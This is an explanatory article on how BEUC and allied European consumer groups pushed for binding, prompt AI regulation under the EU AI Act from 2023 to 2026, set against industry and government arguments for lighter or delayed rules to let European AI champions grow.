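# BEUC and European consumer groups on why AI regulation should not wait for European champions

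## BEUC, the AI Act and the argument for waiting

BEUC, The European Consumer Organisation, is the Brussels umbrella body of Europe's national consumer groups. Since 2023 it has argued that binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) should apply without delay to every company that sells AI in Europe, wherever the company is based. Many business leaders and some politicians prefer lighter or later rules. They argue, in part, that Europe has hardly any companies building the most capable AI models, and should let some grow into "champions", large home-grown firms able to compete with the world's leaders, before regulating them hard. Most of the dispute concerns the EU's AI Act.

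### Who BEUC is

Consumer groups from six member states of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, founded BEUC in 1962. The initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, it has 42 members from 31 countries, a few of them outside the EU, and a staff of more than 50.

Two of BEUC's members matter most for AI. Germany's Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, or vzbv, is itself a federation, and its *Our members* lists 16 regional consumer associations and more than 30 specialised bodies. Norway's Forbrukerrådet, the Consumer Council, dates from 1953 and joined BEUC in 1994. It has 130 staff and, according to BEUC's *Forbrukerrådet*, advises about 100,000 people a year. Norway is outside the EU and its government has no vote on EU laws, so BEUC gives Forbrukerrådet a useful way into the Brussels negotiations.

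BEUC is a lobby group listed in the EU's register of interest representatives, and it has no regulatory power. Its members set its priorities at two general assemblies a year, according to BEUC's *How we work*. It accepts no corporate money. Its income in 2024 was €6.8 million. BEUC's *Financial Information* shows that 35.2% of that came from an EU operating grant, 4.5% from separate EU projects, 29.9% from foundations and 27.6% from members' fees.

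No AI company pays BEUC, but about two fifths of its budget comes from the institutions it lobbies. It has still opposed them. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries a notice of EU co-funding but argues against much of a bill proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The paper is still advocacy, like the industry letters on the other side.

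### How the AI Act works

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. As the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts, Parliament and the national governments then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Gemini and the French firm Mistral's products. These models are trained on broad data, and other companies can build many products on them. During the 2023 negotiations, most people called them foundation models. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages.

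For AI systems, meaning finished products and services, the duties depend on how the system is used. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. At the top level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The second level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams, assists in surgery or decides who gets a loan. At the third level, the Act requires only that people know when they are talking to a machine and that certain AI-made content carry a label. The great majority of systems, such as spam filters and video games, fall into the lowest level and have no new duties.

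Suppose a bank in Lyon (the "deployer") buys credit-scoring software from a company in Texas (the "provider"). The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so before selling the software in the EU, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, use good enough data to limit discrimination, keep logs, write documentation for the authorities and put the system through a conformity assessment. Depending on the type of system, an independent body may have to carry out that assessment. The bank must follow the instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the system, and tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision. An applicant whom the bank turns down based on the score can ask for a clear explanation, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of official answers about the Act. None of these rules applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, moved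 the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act also places duties on makers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Since August 2025 they have had to document how the model works, give certain information to companies that build on it, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of models with "systemic risk", such as models that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes this risk once training uses more than 10^25 operations, although the Commission can add models below that threshold and exempt models above it.

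Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A Texan company therefore has the same duties as a competitor in Munich. Research before a product's release is exempt, and so are systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2 matters more to BEUC's case than any other article because it means the Act can protect European consumers from a bad product even if no European company makes anything similar.

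### Who checks the safety tests

Much of the dispute is about what makes a rule binding. Before a company releases a chatbot built on a very large model, someone should test whether it would help a user attack a hospital's computers. Suppose the company skips the tests.

Under self-regulation, companies set or apply the rules themselves, and either nobody outside checks that they comply or there is no penalty for breaking the rules. The chatbot maker chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. If it skips them, it breaks its own promise, and perhaps nobody outside the company will find out. Its reputation may suffer, but no authority can punish it just for skipping the tests.

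A code backed by law works differently, because the law sets the duty and the code only describes an accepted way to fulfil it. The EU has had such a code for general-purpose models since July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this by other adequate means. The chatbot maker can therefore refuse to sign the code, but it must still evaluate the model. The code gives less legal protection than its supporters sometimes suggest, because only an official European standard creates a presumption that a company has complied. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models.

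The duty in the Act is statutory, meaning that the legislature imposes it directly and a public authority enforces it. That authority is the AI Office, part of the Commission, which can demand the documentation, evaluate the model, order the company to correct the failure and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also make a provider withdraw its model from the EU market, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. In the twelve months before that, the chatbot maker had the same duty, but the Commission could not fine it for a breach.

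The company still runs the first tests itself, and any check by the AI Office comes afterwards. The Commission wants the EU to be able to evaluate models before their release and expects this capacity to be operating by 2027.

### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting is spread across two industry letters from November 2023, when negotiators were settling the last disputed points of the AI Act, and a report from September 2024. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large European industrial companies, wrote one letter. The other, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), had 33 signatories from the digital industry's European and national associations. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report on European competitiveness at the request of the Commission's president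 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

The argument starts from Europe's weak position, which nobody in the dispute denies. The Round Table observed in 2023 that most large AI models already came from outside the EU. DIGITALEUROPE counted barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth over a billion dollars, as European. Draghi's report a year later found that US companies drew 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). The position in 2026 is much the same, according to more than 100 experts whose views appear in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They said that frontier development is still concentrated largely outside the EU and that Europe lacks the computing power and growth capital for it. They thought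 the next one or two years could decide whether Europe catches up.

The argument for waiting also holds that rules burden young firms more than large ones. Draghi made this case most fully, in a passage that the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison quotes at length in *Draghi on Europe*. He wrote that the EU has around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Large companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply, but young ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all. DIGITALEUROPE made a similar point about small firms, estimating that it costs well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market. The Round Table, whose members are large companies, did not make this point and worried instead about industrial companies that use other people's models.

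The Act's reach supports a stronger version of the claim than any of the three put forward. Everyone who sells in Europe faces the same duties, but companies face them at different stages of growth. A start-up in Paris has to comply from its first customers at home, while one in California can grow by selling to Americans and face the Act later, when it can pay for a compliance department.

It is less clear how much of this the AI Act causes. Of the five barriers in Draghi's passage, three are differences between countries: in how they handle patents and other intellectual property, how national authorities apply EU law, and how public procurement works. Postponing a law that applies uniformly across the EU would remove none of them, and the Round Table welcomed the AI Act partly because it could prevent further fragmentation. Draghi's example from the Act was the extra duties for models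 above the computing threshold. A start-up that trains small models never faces those duties, but a European firm that gets close to the frontier does. That is a real worry for anyone who hopes for European champions, but it is separate from the burden on small companies.

In its 2026 paper, BEUC argued that a company's duties should depend on the risk of its AI system more than on its size, because a mid-sized company's credit-scoring or recruitment software can already affect very large numbers of people. BEUC would keep the Act's existing relief for genuinely small firms and European start-ups, but it also wants every high-risk system to comply in full, whatever the size of its maker. These demands are hard to reconcile because some of the relief, such as simpler technical documentation, applies to small makers of high-risk systems.

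Those who favour waiting also warn of dependence. If European firms never grow, other industries will have to buy their AI abroad or do without. Draghi warned that whole industrial sectors could lose market share because they could not exploit AI. According to *Draghi competition report*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, these include advanced robotics, where Europe leads. The Round Table feared that companies would relocate or stop offering AI in Europe. Relocation alone would gain a company little, because the Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever the company is based. Withdrawal is the more serious threat, and it would also leave consumers without the product.

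The conclusion is that rules should be light or late until European firms have had time to grow, but these are separate demands made by different people. In their 2023 letters, neither the Round Table nor DIGITALEUROPE asked for the AI Act as a whole to wait. The Round Table wrote that "Europe needs rules to govern this new technology", and DIGITALEUROPE strongly supported rules for high-risk uses. Both wanted lighter rules for foundation models, though they accepted some obligations even there. DIGITALEUROPE backed the governments, chiefly those of France, Germany and Italy, that wanted to limit the rules for these models to transparency. The Round Table would have required model makers to share information about their data and evaluation tests with the companies that build on the models. Both also argued that a law about risk should regulate what people do with a model rather than the technology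 itself, an objection that doesn't depend on whether Europe has champions.

In his 2024 report, Draghi asked mainly for simpler rules. He praised the aims of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but criticised their complexity and the overlaps between them. The demand for delay came in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act (Euronews, 2025). Two months later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech on the first anniversary of his report, Draghi (2025) proposed pausing only the high-risk stage. He said that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the code for general-purpose models had made responsibilities clearer. The industry letters of 2023 had treated the high-risk rules as the sound core of the Act, but by now they were the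 target for postponement.

None of these people said the rules should start only once Europe had a champion. The chief executives asked for a two-year delay, and Draghi wanted to pause "until we better understand the drawbacks". DIGITALEUROPE came closest when it pleaded with lawmakers not to regulate Europe's new AI companies out of existence "before they get a chance to scale", but its plea concerned only foundation models.

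## 2023: BEUC against self-regulation of foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with systems that had a particular use, such as marking exams. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, and it was unclear how far the proposal covered it. BEUC turned first to the laws already in force. On 30 March 2023 an American campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI's newest model, and the same day BEUC called on European authorities to start their own investigations. In *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said that waiting years for the AI Act to take effect was "not good enough".

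In April BEUC wrote to two networks of national authorities, one for consumer protection and one for product safety. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that BEUC warned that chatbots' convincing but false answers could mislead consumers, and that children were more vulnerable than adults. BEUC published the consumer protection letter on 24 April as *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023). Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video.

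National consumer groups in 14 countries joined the campaign on 20 June, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). Groups in 13 of them alerted their authorities, while France's UFC-Que Choisir supported the campaign with an online warning to consumers.

### The Norwegian report

The groups timed their call to coincide with the Norwegian Consumer Council's report *Ghost in the machine* (2023), to which BEUC and vzbv contributed. It covers systems that outsiders cannot inspect, plausible but false answers, manipulation, discrimination, loss of privacy, easier fraud, environmental damage and the exploitation of low-paid workers.

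One of its examples of manipulation is Replika, an app that simulates a partner, often a romantic one. The chatbot tells users it loves them and appears sad if they seldom open the app. The app also sells extras, including "selfies" of the simulated partner and a virtual marriage. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that Replika was collecting children's personal data without a legal basis. The company then restricted the app so heavily that some users who had grown attached to their companions were heartbroken.

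The Replika case supports BEUC's demand for immediate enforcement, since the Italian authority needed no AI law to act. Its implications for new legislation are less clear, because the Italian finding concerned children's data, and the emotional pressure on adults to buy things was a separate problem. Much of the report's other evidence consists of individual cases and third-party research, which can show that a harm exists but not how common it is.

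The Norwegian Consumer Council also argued against voluntary codes, five months before three governments proposed one for foundation models. The Commission was planning a pact with AI companies to cover the years before the Act applied. The Council objected that such codes tend to settle at the lowest standard everyone will accept, without proper enforcement or independent oversight. It also objected to the timing, because the Commission would be negotiating with companies while helping to settle the law on the same subject, and the companies could use the code to influence the law. The Council wanted independent researchers and public authorities to have the right to audit the models, including their training data.

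In a statement accompanying the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), Pachl urged the EU institutions to resist "the powerful lobbying of Big Tech companies".

### Who decides what is high-risk

By then the AI Act had reached its trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Commission and the Council of the EU (the national governments) settle a law's text. The first round took place on 14 June, the day Parliament adopted its position, and the second on 18 July (Council of the EU, 2023). BEUC published its demands a week after the second round, in *AI and Generative AI* (2023).

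On most points BEUC sided with Parliament, which wanted makers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks, control the quality of their data and document their work. BEUC wanted specific rules for every generative AI system, even outside high-risk uses. Mangin reported in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* that BEUC also asked companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short version for consumers, and to keep a system off the market if they could not reduce a risk they had found.

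BEUC broke with Parliament over the definition of high risk. The Commission's proposal automatically classed any system with a use on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, as high-risk. The national governments then wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament wanted to let providers exempt themselves if they thought their system posed no significant risk. In *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), vzbv, BEUC's German member, argued that the uses on the list were already narrow and plainly risky, and that a provider had every reason to play down the danger. It expected large companies to gain most, because they could best afford to fight over the wording in court.

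In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (7 September 2023), BEUC and 117 other organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, attacked the exemption and blamed it on corporate lobbying. Companies stood to gain from the clause, but two institutions had each written their own version of it, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to lobbying.

The exemption survived in a narrower form, as Article 6(3) of the final Act. A provider can use it only if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs:

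- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment

Software that puts CVs into a standard layout could qualify for the exemption, but software that profiles people cannot, so the Texan company cannot exempt its credit-scoring product. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the Commission tried to remove in 2025. As BEUC had feared, the provider still decides first whether its system is exempt, but an authority can overrule it, and many of the systems that matter most to consumers do not qualify.

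### October 2023: rules for small firms too

BEUC wrote to policymakers again on 2 October, the first day of the third trilogue round. It repeated its demand for automatic classification and added that self-exemption would penalise responsible developers, who would bear costs that others avoided. It also argued that rules for high-risk uses alone would not be enough, because the Act would then barely apply to ChatGPT and Replika, which are not credit-scoring or recruitment tools.

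The letter also opposed limiting the rules on generative AI to the largest companies. BEUC argued that harm to a consumer is the same whichever company causes it, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

The day before the negotiating round on 24 October, BEUC warned in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that leaked documents suggested only systems from very large companies might face adequate rules. It feared that most other systems would have only weak transparency duties. Pachl said that consumers would not trust the digital market "if laws leave key decisions to the big market players". She wanted less power for big companies and no special treatment for small ones. These aims are compatible if public authorities set the rules for everyone, as BEUC wanted.

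None of these statements discussed whether Europe needed AI champions. BEUC's case in 2023 was about what the products might do to their users.

### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal document that governments use to influence a negotiation. They still supported the Act as a whole and said it would give citizens "protection and confidence".

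They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of the models themselves through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, or data sheets on a model's capabilities and limits. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the cards would include intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines and review how developers used the cards. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it should also make suspected violations public.

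Euractiv (2023), a Brussels news outlet, reported that the governments would impose no penalties at first. They would set up a system of sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes, followed by an analysis and an impact assessment. A company that broke its code might therefore have suffered bad publicity, but would not necessarily have been fined. The codes would have been stronger than a private promise but much weaker than the duty Parliament wanted.

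The governments, like the industry groups, argued that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology. They also wanted Europe to compete, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said this approach was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". According to The Decoder, the governments opposed rules for large providers alone because customers might then trust smaller European ones less. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described the commitments as voluntary but binding on small and large providers. The governments were close to BEUC at least on the question of company size.

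The disagreement about uses and technology was harder to settle. In July vzbv had accepted that some risks arise only when a company uses a model for a particular purpose, and that this company should deal with them. But it argued that other risks are in the model from the start, and that only its developer can fix them. A biased model, for example, passes its bias on to every product that other companies build on it. vzbv thought it enough for developers to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, such as a chatbot giving out bomb-making plans or encouraging suicide. Developers would not have to predict every use, which answers part of the governments' objection.

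The Norwegian Consumer Council had described the same problem as it affects a company that builds on another company's model. Klarna, a payments and shopping company, planned to build ChatGPT into its service to recommend products. If the recommendations were skewed, Klarna could not fully explain them to customers or authorities without information from OpenAI. A model card might help if OpenAI put the right information in it.

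### The lobbying

Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, attributed much of the governments' resistance to companies. He wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The share for senior Commission officials was 86%. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all came to Europe to meet leading politicians and officials. OpenAI had publicly called for regulation, but according to the Norwegian Consumer Council it also threatened to leave the EU if the Act was too strict.

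Two European start-ups that developed foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also lobbied their own governments. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs to whom President Emmanuel Macron listened. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

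Vranken was arguing for tighter limits on lobbying, and his meeting counts measure the companies' access, not whether they changed the governments' minds. Ministers who hoped for a national AI industry had their own reasons to agree with Mistral. Still, his account complicates the consumer groups' picture of the opposition. Pachl had warned about Big Tech in June, but by November Europe's own would-be champions were among the American companies' most useful allies.

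BEUC's October statements came before the three-government paper, and it is unclear whether BEUC answered the paper directly. An unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who had contributed to the Norwegian report, asked why any company would follow a rule that nobody enforced. Shrishak (2023), in *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail*, predicted that companies that followed the codes would bear costs that violators avoided. He wrote as though the governments had ruled out penalties for good, when they had only postponed them, but his point about incentives holds for as long as the postponement lasts.

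### The December deal and BEUC's verdict

The negotiators reached a deal in the round that began on 6 December. The three governments lost their main point, because the law itself imposed duties on model makers, backed by fines. But the deal fell some way short of what BEUC wanted, since only makers of models with systemic risk had to test for dangers and reduce them.

BEUC called the result "underwhelming" on 9 December, in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the ban on social scoring, the stricter rules for AI in insurance and the new ways for consumers to seek redress. It objected mainly that the Act focused on high-risk systems and left virtual assistants and AI-powered toys "basically unregulated". Pachl criticised "an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate".

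Her criticism is fair for a companion app like Replika, which under the Act usually has to do little more than tell users that they are talking to a machine. It is partly fair for the self-exemption clause. It is too strong for the makers of the largest models, who run the first tests themselves but have legal duties and can face fines.

The table compares BEUC's wishes with the Act as adopted in 2024.

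| Issue | What BEUC wanted in 2023 | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Every system on the list automatically high-risk | Providers can exempt systems with limited tasks, but not systems that profile people (Article 6) |
| Independent audits | Third-party audits of the models behind chatbots | No general duty to have one; the AI Office can evaluate models itself (Article 92) |
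| Emotion recognition | A ban on consumer uses, or at least high-risk status | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk (Article 5 and Annex III) |
| Complaints | A right to complain to an authority, and to take the authority to court if it fails to act | A right to complain (Article 85), but no new right to sue the authority |
| Collective redress | Court actions for many consumers together | Yes, under the EU's existing law on representative actions (Article 110) |

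BEUC did best on remedies, which help consumers after something has gone wrong, and worst on independent checks before products reach consumers. On emotion recognition it got its second choice, which the gloomy press release of 9 December does not reflect.

### The code of practice

The deal left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. This code differed from the kind the Norwegian Consumer Council had opposed in 2023 because its drafters started after the legislature had fixed the duties. BEUC took part from September 2024. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, and BEUC responded on 1 April with *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

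BEUC praised the openness of the experts who chaired the code's drafting, and considered it an improvement that companies would have to keep a model's standard documentation for ten years after withdrawing it. But it found "significant shortcomings" and focused on those in transparency and the list of systemic risks. It acknowledged that the code could not go beyond the Act, but said the Act left ample room for stronger consumer protection.

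The final code of July 2025 requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation and discrimination had both been among the consumer groups' main worries since the spring of 2023, but discrimination is not one of the four.

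## 2025 and 2026: BEUC against delaying and reopening the AI Act

BEUC called the AI Act underwhelming in December 2023. By 2025 it was defending the Act, because the Commission had started to simplify EU law to help business and planned to include digital rules.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Euronews reported that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. BEUC, Mozilla and other groups objected in April in their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), published by the digital rights group CDT. They argued that a customer can hardly prove that an insurer's AI system discriminated against them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers AI, but according to the signatories it does not cover discrimination or allow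 claims against companies, such as banks, that use someone else's AI system.

The groups wanted new rules under which victims would not have to prove fault. They pointed out that liability rules add no compliance costs before a company launches a product, and that one EU law would replace 27 national systems. That made the directive an odd target for a campaign to simplify rules. But even Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew it in October.

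### The call to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, European chief executives asked for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Companies such as Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz supported the request, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission refused for the time being, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

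Six days later BEUC and 42 other organisations replied in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They opposed any delay or reopening of the text and said there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They also complained that the Commission had still not set up the forum meant to let civil society advise on the Act.

The companies' main argument was that the technical standards were not ready. A standard turns a general duty, such as using good enough data, into steps an engineer can follow. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay, but their letter offered little evidence for this. Even if they were right, the lack of standards would make compliance just as hard for a small software company that had no seat on a standards committee.

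### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus and the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it presented the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

Under the AI Omnibus, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other aids were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for uses such as credit scoring and twelve months for AI inside regulated products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would start anyway on the dates that later became law.

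In the preamble to the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed delays not just in the standards but also in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products. They concluded that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

In *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025), BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called the package "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a December letter to the national governments, he argued that the companies with the most to gain were not European. He also objected that the Commission had done no impact assessment and had not consulted anyone on these particular changes.

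*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), published in January by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the proposals with what companies had asked for. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, an American-led technology lobby, had asked for a delay until at least twelve months after standards or guidance were available. DIGITALEUROPE had also wanted to abolish the register of AI systems, and the Commission proposed removing part of it. The watchdogs put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

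The similarities are striking, but they cannot show whether the lobbyists persuaded the Commission or it already agreed with them. The industry also got less than it wanted, since the Commission offered only six months for many systems and set final dates. On automated decisions, the watchdogs themselves thought insurers had been more influential than Big Tech.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied that large technology companies were a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies, each with one vote. It said it wanted workable rules for industries such as machinery, health technology and energy. The final law partly supports this account, because machinery makers won an exemption.

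### BEUC's six points

BEUC published its detailed response on 5 February 2026. It welcomed the aim of detecting bias, clearer rules on enforcement and more powers for the AI Office.

BEUC's main objection was to the delay. It said that the Commission had relied "exclusively" on industry's calls for more time, and that consumers would face risky systems for longer without the Act's safeguards. If there had to be a delay, BEUC wanted it to be unconditional, limited in time and non-renewable. It also wanted the labelling duties and the right to an explanation to start on the original date.

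The duties are in the Act, and a company can show that it has met them without a standard, so the claim that companies cannot comply before standards exist is too strong. But the company then has to guess what an authority will accept, and a wrong guess could mean redesigning a product. If a product needs an independent assessment and the national system for this is not ready, the company can do little about it. BEUC ignored this problem when it wrote "exclusively", although it acknowledged elsewhere in the same paper that governments were still setting up their supervision.

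BEUC's fallback position was stronger than its opposition to any delay. The late standards may justify more time for testing and documentation, but a bank does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software helped assess them.

BEUC also defended the requirement that companies register any system they exempt from the high-risk rules, as the 2023 compromise allows them to do. The Commission wanted to drop this registration to save companies work. BEUC replied that companies already had to document their reasons, so registering would take little extra effort, and that without it outsiders could not see how often companies used the exemption. This is a good argument, because dropping registration would have saved companies very little and removed the main public check on the exemption.

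The dispute over sensitive data was more evenly balanced. The Commission wanted to let many more companies use data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. BEUC feared that companies would decide for themselves when this was necessary and then reuse the data. It said other methods did not need such data, but the example it cited was a paper on algorithmic trading. The legislators answered that bias can also arise in systems outside the high-risk category, and that correcting it is in the public interest. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity will struggle to find out whether it treats minorities worse. BEUC's demand for outside checks is more convincing than its suggestion that lawmakers could reject the change entirely.

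BEUC opposed extending small firms' relief to "small mid-caps", companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. This extension brought the argument about European champions into the law most directly. The legislators said mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than smaller firms, and that a company should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises as it grows. BEUC thought companies of this size could afford compliance staff, and that the change would hurt smaller start-ups by removing an advantage they had over better-resourced competitors.

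The Act's AI literacy rule required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with encouragement from public authorities, because it considered the duty a burden, particularly for smaller firms. BEUC objected that encouragement is almost impossible to enforce.

The Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. BEUC supported stronger EU enforcement but doubted that the Office had enough staff and money. "One bottleneck should not replace another," it wrote. It also wanted national authorities to keep direct access to companies' documents.

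### From Parliament's vote to the final law

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. It kept the register but wanted to move many AI products out of the Act's direct scope and leave them to sector-specific rules. In BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), Reyna warned that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could escape the Act's strictest duties.

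Parliament also proposed banning AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. BEUC, which usually asks for stricter rules, welcomed this cautiously. In *AI Omnibus*, a list of requests for the April negotiations, it warned that a badly drafted ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. The final ban covers systems intended to make such images, and systems that can foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators said that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how a developer releases the system, including whether it is open source.

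The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Toys and medical devices stayed in the Act, but machinery moved to its own sector's rules. The deal also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties for other products later, but only where a sector's own rules give equivalent protection. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) treated this power as an invitation to further deregulation, although the law is narrower than that. Someone will still have to judge what is equivalent. In July, BEUC and doctors' and hospitals' organisations were already asking policymakers to keep medical devices in the Act.

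Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Issue | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | What BEUC wanted | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Six months after standards are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | No delay, or at least a fixed and final date | 2 December 2027 |
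| AI in regulated products | Twelve months after standards are ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | No delay and no narrower scope | 2 August 2028, with machinery under separate rules |
| Labelling of AI-made content by systems already on the market | A longer grace period | Original date; by April, November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Register of self-exempted systems | Abolish | Keep in full | Kept, with less detail |
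| Relief for small mid-caps | Introduce | Reject | Introduced |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allow for more companies | Reject or limit strictly | Allowed for more companies if strictly necessary |
| AI literacy | Public authorities encourage it | Companies ensure it | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI Office | More powers | More powers, with enough staff and money | More powers, with a call for enough staff and money in the preamble |
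| AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | No new ban | A carefully drafted ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

BEUC failed to prevent the delay but got fixed dates instead of conditional ones. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC called the new ban "long overdue" after people had used Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. It still considered the law a significant setback.

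Some critics who consider the Act too strict were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". A later date does not change the rules these critics object to. BEUC, for its part, cannot be sure that the new dates will hold, because legislators can change them again.

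### A loan applicant before December 2027

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan at the bank in Lyon that uses the Texan company's credit-scoring software. The software gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down.

Until 2 December 2027 the AI Act gives her very little protection. The Texan company does not have to show that it has dealt with bias in the software, and the Act does not oblige the bank to tell her that AI played a part. She cannot use the Act's right to an explanation either, because it depends on the high-risk classification, which lawmakers have also postponed. vzbv's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) had warned of this effect the previous October. The Act's existing bans do apply, but they do not cover ordinary credit scoring.

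The GDPR, an older law, gives her more rights. She can ask the bank for a copy of her data and, if software alone made the decision, for an explanation and a review by a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the bank cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee sign the refusal. The GDPR still allows automated decisions in some circumstances, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstated the ruling when they described it as forbidding banks to use such scores to decide on loans.

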